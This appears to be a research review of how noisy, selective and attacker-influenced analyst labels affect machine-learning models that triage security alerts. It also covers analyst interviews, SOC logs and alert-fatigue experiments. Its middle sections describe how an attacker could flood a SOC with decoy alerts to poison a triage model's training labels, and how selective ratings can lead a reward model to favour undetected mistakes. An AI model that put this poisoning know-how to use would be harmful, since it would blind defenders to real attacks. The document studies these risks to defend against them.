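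Researchers have proposed several substitutes for extra labels. One is a set of cases whose true class is certain, known as anchor points. Planted attacks would work as anchor points if they covered each kind of alert. Another is to use the labels of a case's two nearest neighbours, assuming that all three share the same true class and error rates. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which more than 99% of cases shared a class with both neighbours when the similarity software was trained on clean labels, and roughly 80% or more when it was trained on noisy ones. However, the nearest neighbours of an imitation attack are probably genuine administrative activity, so the assumption fails for the attacks where a substitute is most needed.

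*Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes instead that similar cases have similar error rates. It reports better results than earlier methods on four artificial datasets and two real ones. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) proposes supplying the missing information with a confidence score for each label. This would help where analysts know they are guessing, but an analyst who closes an imitation attack because it looks routine may be quite sure of the verdict, and the score would then not flag the error.

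Many developers ignore the problem. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) calls one error rate per class the standard assumption and notes that it has worked in practice even where the noise may vary from case to case. That is some reason to try the simple correction first. But a model with good average accuracy can still miss nearly all of one rare kind of attack, and the records won't show it. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* similarly concludes that observational data can't distinguish a biased diagnosis from a real difference between groups of patients, so telling them apart may take a dedicated experiment.

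### Errors chosen by an attacker

All the errors so far come from people who are trying to give the right answer. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, study the worst case, in which each training example has a probability β (beta) of coming from an adversary. The adversary chooses both the example and its label, and knows the correct rule and the current state of the learning algorithm. Kearns and Li prove that for almost any learning problem, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε (epsilon) on both classes unless

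β < ε / (1 + ε)

A learner can reach 90% accuracy only if the adversary controls less than about 9% of the examples. More data doesn't raise this limit, though enough data can overcome random errors at any rate below 50%. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that in several models with an adversary, the noise rate is essentially a lower limit on any algorithm's error rate.

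The proof constructs two worlds that produce identical data. In the first, a remote-access tool is a sign of attack and a script is harmless, while in the second it is the reverse. Suppose the first world is real and, of 100 genuine attack examples, 10 involve the tool and 90 involve behaviour that is hostile in both worlds. The adversary adds 10 examples of the script, labelled as attacks. In the second world, the 10 genuine examples involve the script and the adversary adds 10 of the tool. The adversary does the same with the harmless examples. Because the data are the same either way, the algorithm cannot distinguish the worlds, and if it learns the wrong one, its error rate is 10%. The adversary needed to add only 10 of the 110 attack examples, which is 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%.

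An attacker can add examples to a SOC's records by setting off alerts, without breaking into the database. Suppose a group of similar alerts contains 50 attacks and 50 harmless alerts. The attacker uses a laptop they already control to trigger 950 more harmless alerts of the same kind, and analysts correctly close them all. The recorded share of attacks falls from 50% to just under 5%. A tool that escalates a group's alerts only when that share is above 5% then starts closing all of them, including those from the real attack that follows. Correcting for analysts' error rates would not help, because every verdict was right.

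Kearns and Li's model covers this kind of flooding because their adversary chooses which examples appear as well as how they are labelled. If a SOC wants at most 1% errors on each class, the limit on β is about 1%. With 10,000 alerts a day, nearly all harmless, about 100 planted alerts a day would reach that limit for the harmless class. Attack examples are much scarcer. If analysts record ten a day, one successful decoy every ten days would reach the limit for that class.

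The guarantees end at these figures, but a real flood may do less damage than the worst case because few attackers know the model's exact state. More encouragingly, Kearns and Li also show that, with enough data, a rule that contradicts close to the fewest possible labels has an error rate below ε as long as β is below a quarter of ε. For a 10% error target, less than 2.5% of the examples can be planted. Neither result accounts for the extra mistakes analysts make on genuine alerts while busy with the flood.

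### Outputs that nobody rates

Most outputs of an AI assistant never get a rating. Feedback is selective if the chance of a rating depends on the quality of the output. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) formalises a closely related problem, using bail decisions as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if the judge released them, so the known outcomes used to train or test a model don't include what the detained defendants would have done. The paper's method for comparing a model with human judges, called contraction, uses the differences between decision-makers. In a SOC, an analyst who escalates readily would likewise reveal the outcome of some alerts that colleagues would have closed.

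Doctors have long known a version of this problem as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients get the definitive test. A SOC that sends only escalated alerts to Tier 2 creates the same bias, because nobody verifies the alerts that Tier 1 closed.

An invented example shows how selective ratings can mislead. An assistant writes 1,000 alert summaries, of which 700 are right. Analysts notice the mistake in only 60 of the 300 wrong ones. They give a thumbs-up to one in ten summaries that seem fine to them, and a thumbs-down to one in five of those where they notice a mistake.

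| | Summaries | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 70 | 0 |
| Wrong, mistake unnoticed | 240 | 24 | 0 |
| Wrong, mistake noticed | 60 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 94 | 12 |

Of the 106 ratings, 94 (89%) are positive, although only 70% of the summaries are right. Microsoft has reported the same positive rate for one of its security tools, and the example shows that a rate this high can occur even when many errors go unnoticed.

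A reward model also could not learn from these ratings to distinguish correct summaries from summaries with unnoticed mistakes, because both get a thumbs-up equally often and never get a thumbs-down. Training the assistant on the predicted rating would therefore discourage the mistakes that analysts notice but not the ones they miss. As with imitation attacks, the error is case-dependent, but here it occurs on summaries whose mistakes are hard to notice.

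In other settings, raw ratings make a system look worse than it is, because dissatisfied users are more likely to respond. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed language model whose ratings were 34% positive when its estimated true quality was 83%. The direction of the bias depends on how many mistakes users notice and how much more likely they are to complain than to praise. Neither can be determined from the ratings alone.

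A user who gives no feedback may still have liked the answer. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider actions such as copying an answer, which users often do with factual answers but seldom in casual conversation, however satisfied they are. Their method trains one model to predict whether the user liked an answer and another to predict whether the user would act if they liked it. It then divides the silent cases among three possibilities: the user liked the answer but didn't act, disliked it but would have acted if they had liked it, or disliked it and wouldn't have acted either way. Wang and colleagues prove that the reward model is unbiased if these estimated probabilities are correct. But the method assumes that anyone who copied an answer liked it, and a user can like a summary that is wrong, so in the example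 it would accept all 24 mistaken thumbs-ups.

### Asking for ratings at random

The developer can remove this selection by requesting ratings on a random sample, for example 100 of the 1,000 summaries. A summary's quality then can't influence whether it gets rated, provided the analyst answers every request. If analysts skip the difficult summaries, the ratings are selective again.

The sample also makes the volunteered ratings more useful, because it shows how likely analysts were to give them. Each rating then counts in inverse proportion to that likelihood, so a rating that analysts had a 10% chance of giving counts as ten. In the example, a complete set of answers would show that analysts dislike about 6% of summaries, or 60 in 1,000. They volunteered only 12 thumbs-downs, so they rated 20% of the summaries they disliked, and each thumbs-down counts as five. They gave a thumbs-up to 10%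 of the summaries they liked, so those 94 ratings count as 940.

The weighted result is 940 thumbs-ups and 60 thumbs-downs, or 94% positive, which is further from the true 70% than the raw 89%. Weighting correctly recovered what analysts would have said if all of them had answered, but they would have approved 240 wrong summaries. The raw figure was closer only because annoyed analysts responded more often, which offset some of the unnoticed mistakes.

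Estimating the true share of correct summaries requires more accurate ratings of the sample. If an investigator checked each of the 100 summaries against the evidence, about 70 would be right, with a margin of about 9 percentage points either way. At an hour each, the checks would take 100 hours. Collecting 100 more quick ratings would take far less time but would only estimate the 94% more precisely.

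Weighting without a random sample requires assumptions about why people respond. Morandi and Viswanathan tested this on about 10,000 answers from language models, using GPT-4's scores in place of the truth, which put the share of good answers at 62%. They then simulated ratings that were always accurate but often missing. When the chance of a rating depended only on the topic, weighting by each topic's response rate gave an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of that figure. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, the same method gave an estimate 25 points too low. Adding rough prior knowledge of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond cut the error to 8 points, but the range of plausible values still ran from 38% to 72%.

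Information that never reaches the records causes a similar problem. An analyst might close an alert after phoning the finance department, but the log might show only the closure. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when decision-makers see more than the data contain, the data support only a range of possible answers. A single answer requires that the recorded features account for which cases get a label, and that every kind of case has some chance of getting one.

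### When the model closes the alerts

A model that closes alerts automatically can reduce an alert's chance of being labelled to zero. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that weighting methods need every case to have some chance of a label, and that this is rarely realistic because cases that people always screen out never appear in the labelled data. Weighting cannot make up for their absence, because it only changes how much the existing examples count.

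Suppose the model learned from the 100 imitation attacks, of which analysts caught 40, and so estimates a 40% chance that a similar alert is an attack. With a 50% cut-off, it closes all such alerts, and analysts stop seeing them. If the next round of training counts these closures as "harmless" labels, another 100 attacks reduce the share labelled as attacks from 40% to 20%, and 200 more reduce it to 10%. Lowering the cut-off to 30% would have sent these alerts back to analysts before the first such round, but not after it. Leaving automatic closures out of the training data would hold the estimate at 40%, but the model would never learn that it was wrong.

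Meanwhile, the model's measured performance can look excellent. Every attack in the new records is one that the model escalated, so its recall on those records is 100%, whatever it missed. Its precision can still be measured, because analysts examine the alerts it escalates. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the general difficulty of evaluating a new system with data collected under the decision system it is meant to improve. When the model closes alerts automatically, it is part of that decision system.

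To keep some labels coming, the SOC can send analysts a random share of the alerts that the model would close. If the model closes 9,000 alerts a day, a 1% sample is 90 alerts, which take seven and a half hours to review at five minutes each. Each attack found in the sample represents about 100 among the closures. But if five of the 9,000 are imitation attacks, the sample will include one about every 20 days, and analysts who miss 60% of them will record one about every 50 days. Spending an hour on each alert might catch more, but would take 90 hours of work a day. Replaying known attacks through the model shows much sooner whether it would close them, but only covers the kinds of attack that somebody thought to replay.

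## Interviews and logs: what alert overload looks like at work

Interviews with analysts and logs from working SOCs show small teams receiving far more alerts than they can examine, most of them harmless. These teams face pressure both to close alerts and to escalate them. This evidence shows where verdicts could go wrong, but not how often they do.

### What analysts call a false positive

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. Five of the SOCs monitored other organisations' networks for a fee. The researchers recruited interviewees through senior managers rather than at random, so the study can show what happens in SOCs but not how common it is.

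In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produce false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve said that most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts. But when asked whether these systems were inadequate at detecting attacks, six agreed and seven disagreed.

The interviews help explain how people can complain about false positives without thinking the tools are bad. The 99% in the paper's title comes from one lead analyst, who said "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and added that the team still had to look at them. Other interviewees distinguished false alarms, which have no security event behind them, from "benign triggers", their name for benign positives. One manager gave the example of a rule that detects outdated versions of Java. The rule works as intended, but many companies run old versions, so it produces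 a flood of alerts.

Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consists mostly of benign positives. They base this on comments from two people, the manager with the Java example and an incident responder who called the probability of a benign trigger "usually very high", neither of whom gave a count.

Some alerts don't fit neatly into either class. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alert because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers try to inject into websites. These alerts could be called benign positives, because the rule matched the words it was written to detect, or false positives, because nobody had sent a database command.

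The right verdict also often depended on facts that weren't in the alert. One team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic before learning that it came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. Another team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to an outside company, then learned that the customer had recently bought that company. A model trained on that verdict alone may learn that heavy traffic to an unfamiliar company is harmless.

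### Why other interviewees were less worried

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed eight analysts and ten managers from six industries, including airlines, education and finance. Fifteen of the 18 said false positives were not a major issue. (According to the paper's introduction, nobody thought they were, but the detailed results list one analyst and two managers who did.) The most common complaint was that the SOC couldn't see all the devices on its network.

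These findings seem to contradict those of Alahmadi and colleagues, but the two teams asked different questions. An analyst can see false positives every day and still not consider them a major problem if the team has a routine for dealing with them. All of Kokulu and colleagues' interviewees had such a routine, called tuning, in which they correct the system whenever they find a false positive. But one manager said he could eliminate every false positive only by missing some real attacks. A SOC with few false positives may have good rules, or rules that no longer detect much.

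The two studies also cover somewhat different SOCs. Thirteen of Kokulu and colleagues' 18 interviewees worked in internal SOCs, compared with 11 of Alahmadi and colleagues' 21. In Alahmadi and colleagues' study, five people described intrusion detection alerts as mostly false. One came from each of the five outsourced providers, and none came from the two internal SOCs. That could be because internal analysts know their network better, while a provider sees only what the customer agrees to share. But this is weak evidence of a difference, because the interviewers didn't discuss every question in depth with everyone, and one internal analyst also called false positives the tedious part of the job.

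The difference in questions probably explains most of the disagreement, and the type of SOC may explain some of the rest. Neither team counted alerts, so neither can say how many were false.

### Four years of logs from one SOC

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, did count them. They obtained 115.6 million alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre at the University of Illinois with a nine-person SOC. The alerts run from April 2018 to July 2022, with a gap of a few months in 2020, and all come from one network monitoring tool, so the SOC's full load was higher. The researchers classified the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards:

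| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign positive | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

If only successful attacks count, the base rate is about one alert in 13,000, far below the 0.1% and 1% in the earlier examples. If failed attempts also count, the base rate is 27%. Nearly all the failed attempts were scans, in which someone probes many computers for a way in, and the SOC's software blocked them automatically. A classifier with 90% recall that wrongly flags 1% of the other alerts would have a precision of 0.7% under the first definition and 97% under the second. A triage tool's precision is hard to interpret unless the developer says whether a failed scan counts as an attack.

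The 1,114 alerts come from only three attacks. In one, an intruder took over a database server and used it to scan other computers and guess their passwords, which set off 1,101 alerts. The other two attacks produced the remaining 13. A model trained on this data would have three examples of a successful attack, one of them repeated about a thousand times.

The logs give some support to the claim that most "false positives" are benign positives, since benign positives make up 64% of the alerts with a known cause. But the mix is peculiar to this SOC. About 2.7 million of the benign positives came from security tests that outside firms ran with the SOC, mostly tests for a single software flaw in early 2022. Another 2.6 million were mostly reports of failures in the logging system. The centre also lets outside researchers connect to its computers, which makes attacks harder to tell from normal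 use than on a typical company network.

Yang and colleagues worked out these classes afterwards with two of the SOC's analysts, rather than taking them from the analysts' verdicts. They used incident reports, blocking records and hand-written rules for each type of alert. A developer who used the SOC's automatic blocks as "attack" labels would have trained a model on many mistakes. The blocking system was meant to act only on clear signs of an attack, but about 39% of the 6.5 million alerts it handled turned out to be benign positives. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system and never documented.

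Even after all this work, the researchers couldn't explain 24% of the alerts, which may include attacks that the SOC missed. Of the 11 successful attacks known from the full period, four raised no relevant alert, and the SOC learned of them from users or other outside sources. A model can't learn about such attacks from analysts' verdicts, however careful the analysts are, because they have no relevant alert to judge.

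About 90 of the centre's incident reports, which go back to 2002, also give the hour when people noticed the attack. Most attacks began outside working hours, but the SOC discovered most of them during working hours, especially between 8 and 10 in the morning. In the database attack, the first alert came at 03:44 and an analyst recognised the problem at 07:11. The reports record only this delay, not whether analysts judge night-time alerts less carefully. If they do, the errors will be concentrated in the kinds of attack that happen at night.

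### Alerts that get little or no attention

After automatic blocking, the Illinois SOC still had about 13,764 alerts a day. Spending five minutes on each would take 1,147 hours, but nine people working eight hours each have only 72. The team can't have examined most of these alerts individually, although many, such as the logging failures, didn't need to be.

Response times from another SOC became public after a 2023 data breach at Capita, a British outsourcing company. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, reports in its *Capita plc and CPSL monetary penalty notice* (2025) that Capita aimed to respond to 95% of its second-most-urgent alerts within an hour. From November 2022 to March 2023, it did so for between 19% and 29% of them each month, often with one analyst per shift. Capita took 58 hours to respond to the alert that marked the start of the breach, while the attacker took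 over an administrator's account in just over four hours.

Capita said it had been handling an unusually high number of alerts. Alerts at this level had doubled in March compared with the previous six months, but the SOC had met its target even less often in December and January, when there were fewer. The backlog was normal, not the result of one bad week. Late verdicts can still be right, and may even be better informed, because more of the attack has happened by then. The SOC isolated the infected laptop after software detected the theft of passwords, and put it back into use when a virus scan came back clean. By then the attacker had reached other systems, so a verdict based on the state of the laptop would have missed most of the attack.

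More recent figures come from *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automated attack investigation that includes data from a SOC in December 2025. Hundreds of alerts a day still needed manual work after filtering, and analysts in a user study took 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts would take 75 hours. The researchers also found that more than half of a random sample of 596 alerts were first-time occurrences. For these, neither an analyst nor a model could look up an earlier classification of the same alert.

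Two 2026 surveys estimate how many alerts go uninvestigated, but companies that sell AI tools for SOCs paid for both. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, for the vendor Crogl. The average organisation in that survey had 4,330 alerts a day, seven people to handle them, and time to investigate 37%. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) describes a survey for the vendor Prophet Security. Its 250 respondents, all security professionals, reported leaving 28% of alerts uninvestigated and spending an average of 75 minutes on each investigation.

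The figures are hard to reconcile. In the Ponemon survey, seven people investigate about 1,600 alerts a day, which leaves roughly two minutes per alert in an eight-hour shift. At 75 minutes per alert, they would get through about 45, or 1% of the total. "Investigated" must therefore mean anything from a glance to a full inquiry, so these percentages don't show how often analysts looked carefully at the evidence before reaching a verdict.

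An unexamined alert affects training differently depending on how it is handled. If it stays open, it has no verdict, and a developer can leave it out of the training data. If someone closes it along with hundreds of others, it gets a "harmless" label that looks the same as one given after careful review. If someone switches off the rule that produced it, the model gets no new examples of that alert. In the Prophet survey, two in five respondents had disabled a rule, or considered doing so, because of the volume of alerts.

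There is little direct evidence on how often analysts close alerts in bulk. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression rules among analysts' coping habits and cite Alahmadi and colleagues, but the main text of the Alahmadi study doesn't describe such rules. Its closest finding is that 47% of survey respondents used an alert's severity rating to decide how to process it. A SOC could look for bulk closing in its own records by searching for groups of alerts that one analyst gave the same verdict within a few seconds. Closing alerts in bulk can be sensible, as with a thousand logging failures, so the SOC would need to re-examine a sample from each group to find out whether it contained attacks.

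### Pressure to close and pressure to escalate

Common performance measures reward analysts for finishing cases, whether or not they reach the right answer. Managers in Kokulu and colleagues' study tracked the number of tickets (case records) per analyst, the average time to close an incident and the number of incidents still open. Half of the analysts who discussed these measures considered them inefficient, compared with one in ten managers. One analyst said counting events was a way to make a SOC look like it was improving.

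The same kind of measure is still common. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, reports that the number of incidents handled was the most common SOC metric for the tenth year in a row, used by 70% of the roughly 150 people who answered that part of the survey. The SANS Institute, the training organisation that ran the survey, counts 86 SOC analysts among its 444 respondents. Managers and staff also still disagree about working conditions. In a separate survey of 69 security leaders, 59% said management pays close attention to the SOC's hiring and retention needs, while only 32% of practitioners in the main survey agreed.

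Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees described pressure on outsourced SOCs to report anything suspicious, because a missed attack could make the provider look incompetent or lead to a fine. One engineer said that most analysts were "afraid not to raise them to the customer". The customer may then call the alert a false positive simply because it already knew about the activity. The researchers also mention the opposite pressure, to close tickets, but they cite earlier research for it.

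A software company that trains one model on verdicts from many SOCs could therefore be combining teams with opposite biases. A correction based on their average miss rate would be wrong for both kinds of team, so the company would need to estimate error rates for each SOC separately.

Knowing analysts' incentives isn't enough to tell how often they give in to them, and the overall rate can't be estimated from known failures. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. Its SOC in Bangalore noticed an alert about the malware and escalated it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. A developer who always treated the later decision as a correction would have replaced Bangalore's correct label with a wrong one. This mistake is known because the breach was discovered, but known failures don't include alerts that analysts wrongly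 closed when nobody later discovered the attack.

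## Experiments: how false alarms and workload affect accuracy

In an experiment, the researcher knows which alerts are attacks and can count every miss and false alarm, which nobody can do with a SOC's own records. The clearest finding is that people become less willing to call an item an attack when attacks are rare or when an AI tool has just called the item harmless. There is less evidence that they become worse at telling attacks from harmless activity, and the best study of long hours found no effect on decisions.

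### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose an analyst judges how suspicious each alert is. Attacks look more suspicious on average, but some harmless alerts look more suspicious than some attacks. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, *c*, is the level of suspicion above which the analyst says "attack", measured from the midpoint between the averages.

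If the impressions for each class follow bell curves of the same width, both numbers follow from the miss rate *m* and the false-flag rate *f*:

*d′* = *z*(1 − *m*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(1 − *m*) + *z*(*f*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The table shows what happens when an analyst loses sensitivity or adopts a stricter criterion.

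| | Starting point | Lower sensitivity | Stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d′* | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Miss rate | 16% | 31% | 50% |
| False-flag rate | 16% | 31% | 2% |
| True probability above which a model trained on the labels calls an attack | 0.50 | 0.50 | never |

Analysts with lower sensitivity are less able to tell attacks from false alarms, so they mislabel some of both. A model trained on their labels needs about three times as many, but its cut-off stays correct. When analysts use a stricter criterion, they require stronger evidence before they label an alert as an attack. More of their errors are then missed attacks, which shifts the model's cut-off.

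A strict criterion can be reasonable when attacks are rare. With base rate *b*, the criterion that minimizes total errors is ln((1 − *b*)/*b*)/*d′*. For an analyst with a *d′* of 2, this is 0 when half the alerts are attacks and 2.3 when 1% are. At 2.3, the analyst misses 90% of attacks. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false flag, the criterion that minimizes total harm at a 1% base rate is 0. Analysts who become stricter may therefore be responding sensibly to the alerts they see, while giving less weight to misses than their employer would.

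Neither number shows whether errors are case-dependent. Only the results for individual alerts can reveal whether the same ones go wrong every time.

### When most alerts are false

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested whether people judge alerts less accurately when more of them are false. It used 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, few of whom were security professionals. According to *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019), 41 came from two university courses, one on web pages and one on information security. Nine answered an email to computing students and colleagues, and two were family members.

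Each participant played a junior analyst and decided whether to escalate 50 simulated "impossible travel" alerts, in which one account logs in from two places too far apart for the time between the logins, such as Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. The alerts also gave the number of successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider, and the likelihood that the user had a VPN, which can make someone appear to be in another country. A written playbook listed typical travel times and explained some harmless causes. Participants practised on five alerts first. After that, nobody told them whether their answers were right or how many alerts were false.

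For 25 participants, half the alerts were real attacks. For another 26 participants, seven alerts were real and 43 (86%) were false. Most of these false alarms would count as benign positives, since the logins did take place. The researchers discarded the answers of one person who failed an attention check.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Median recall | 83% | 86% |
| Mean recall | 78% | 69% |
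| Median precision | 80% | 33% |
| Mean share of all alerts judged correctly | 75% | 76% |
| Median time for the task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in recall, which Layman and Roden call sensitivity, was not. The 86% group had only seven attacks, so a single miss lowered a participant's recall by 14 percentage points.

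Precision was lower in the 86% group mostly because its participants saw 43 false alarms instead of 25. The averages in the table imply that they escalated about 23% of those false alarms, compared with 28% in the 50% group. If they had made errors at the same rates as the 50% group, their precision would have been about 31%, close to the actual 33%. The same averages give a *d′* of about 1.4 in the 50% group and 1.2 in the 86% group, with the criterion moving from about −0.1 to 0.1. The change in criterion would be a slight shift towards closing alerts, but the experiment was too small to confirm it.

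The 86% group's extra time per alert (21 seconds instead of 16) is harder to explain, because participants reported the same confidence and a similar mental workload. They may have seen too few attacks to learn what one looks like. Layman and Roden cite a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues that supports this idea. People trained on alerts of which 52% were threats later found more threats and raised fewer false flags than people trained on 12%, on the same test. They made fewer errors of both kinds, so the groups differed mainly in sensitivity.

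Some alerts misled most participants in *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020). The lowest share of participants to get an alert right was 29% in the 50% group and 16% in the 86% group. Four of the harder alerts in the 50% group involved a traveller's phone that had connected through its home country. The playbook mentioned this cause, but only in a line near the end that participants may not have read or remembered. Training gaps like this can cause errors that depend on the case, even in people who are fully attentive.

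The correct answers can be uncertain even in a simulation. Roden's thesis puts the share of false alarms in the harder condition at 96%, not 86%, and reports recall near 100% for that group and about 90% for the other. The correct answers to some alerts therefore probably changed between the thesis and the later paper, which would also have changed the apparent effect of false alarms on recall.

The experiment varied the share of false alarms, but not the hours worked or the length of the queue. Everyone judged the same number of alerts and finished in under an hour, so the results provide little evidence about overload.

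Other experiments on detection software also found little harm from false alarms. Cooke (2019), in *A Comparative Study of the Influence of Level of Automation and Reliability*, gave 172 psychology students a simulated detection system that was right 60%, 80% or 95% of the time and found no difference in their performance. Sommestad and Hunstad (2013), in *Intrusion detection and the role of the system administrator*, attacked five computer networks over four days while a system administrator filtered the alarms. The administrator significantly raised the share of alarms that were real attacks without significantly lowering the chance of detecting an attack.

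### When attacks are rare

In Layman and Roden's harder condition, 14% of alerts were attacks, far more than in most SOCs. Psychologists have tested rarer targets, mostly in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of luggage or a tumour in a scan. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition with targets in 40–60% of trials and one with targets in 1–30%, most often 2–5%.

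When targets were rare, people were less willing to report one. Their criterion for doing so was stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity didn't reliably change. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which making targets rarer was enough to raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. They found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

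When attacks are rare, a shift like this leads to more misses but fewer errors overall, as with the overloaded team described earlier. For example, an analyst might at first miss 10% of attacks and flag 10% of harmless alerts. If the analyst became strict enough to miss 35% of attacks, but was still as good at telling attacks from harmless alerts, they would flag only about 1.5% of the harmless ones.

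The evidence for security tasks is more limited. Roden describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which 30 participants each judged 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks, depending on the participant's group. (Kaspersky, the antivirus company, says there were 33 participants, all students.) Participants detected a smaller share of attacks as attacks became rarer, and Layman and Roden say the effect appeared only at 1%. But 1% of 300 emails is three attacks, so ten people in that group would have seen only about 30 attacks in total.

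Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate the result with real emails, and more of them. Sensitivity, criterion and miss rate did not differ significantly whether phishing emails (which try to trick people into giving away passwords or other private information) made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the total. Rarity clearly affects people searching images, but it may not affect people judging emails or alerts in the same way.

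Feedback may explain part of the disagreement. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted about one standard deviation further when participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. In some experiments on categorizing items, people who got no feedback shifted the other way, counting more items as targets as real targets became rare. Participants in Layman and Roden's experiment got no feedback, which might be why their criterion barely moved.

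Feedback in a SOC is more one-sided than laboratory feedback, which also reveals misses. Only escalated alerts are reviewed again in a SOC, so feedback there could shift analysts' criterion even further towards closing alerts.

Feedback should also be able to push the criterion back towards reporting. Caruso and colleagues describe a breast-screening experiment in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them flag too readily. In other experiments, a short run of frequent targets with feedback made participants more willing to report targets afterwards, when targets were rare again. A SOC that plants attacks to measure its miss rate may therefore lower that rate if it tells analysts what they missed. This would improve security, but a miss rate estimated before the change would no longer apply to labels made after it.

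### Too many alerts or too many hours

Medicine has much larger studies of alert fatigue, because clinics' software records how staff respond to each alert. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined about 1.6 million alerts to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. They tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts: overload, where clinicians can't pick out the useful alerts from the rest, and desensitisation, where people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

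Most of the alerts were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and a typical clinician accepted 19% of these reminders. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder a clinician got per visit, so a rate of 20% would become 14%. It was also 10% lower for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients and visits a clinician handled made no difference.

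Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitisation either. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination in people over 65 lost acceptance after an early peak, and many of them had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season.

Clinicians who accept fewer alerts aren't necessarily making worse decisions. A clinician who dismisses the same reminder four times may be right every time, and the researchers didn't check. They cite a smaller study in which experts judged whether clinicians had been wrong to dismiss drug-interaction warnings. The only factor linked to wrong dismissals was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time. This is closer to evidence of error, but the researchers also cite a review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share dismissed.

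Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of long hours in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, analysing 231,076 calls to 174 nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. The nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care on a five-point scale. The researchers set their predictions and methods before they had access to the data. They expected tired nurses to fall back on their own most common rating for each type of complaint, and to be more cautious by rating calls as more urgent.

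The main comparison used the hours when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. Calls reach nurses in a nearly random order, so both shifts get similar patients at the same time of day. The morning nurses had been at work for an average of 6.5 hours and had taken 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and four calls for the afternoon nurses. The odds that a morning nurse would choose their usual rating were 1.07 times as high as for an afternoon nurse, with a plausible range of 0.94 to 1.20. Morning nurses' urgency ratings were higher by 0.05 standard deviations. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after a break, and found small differences in the opposite direction from their predictions. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

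Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 15% of calls at around 8 in the morning and 21% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues attribute this mostly to the mix of calls changing over the day, but a simpler analysis of the same data would have made it look like fatigue. A SOC that compared its closing rates by hour would face the same problem, since night alerts may also differ from daytime ones. Comparing analysts from overlapping shifts would avoid this.

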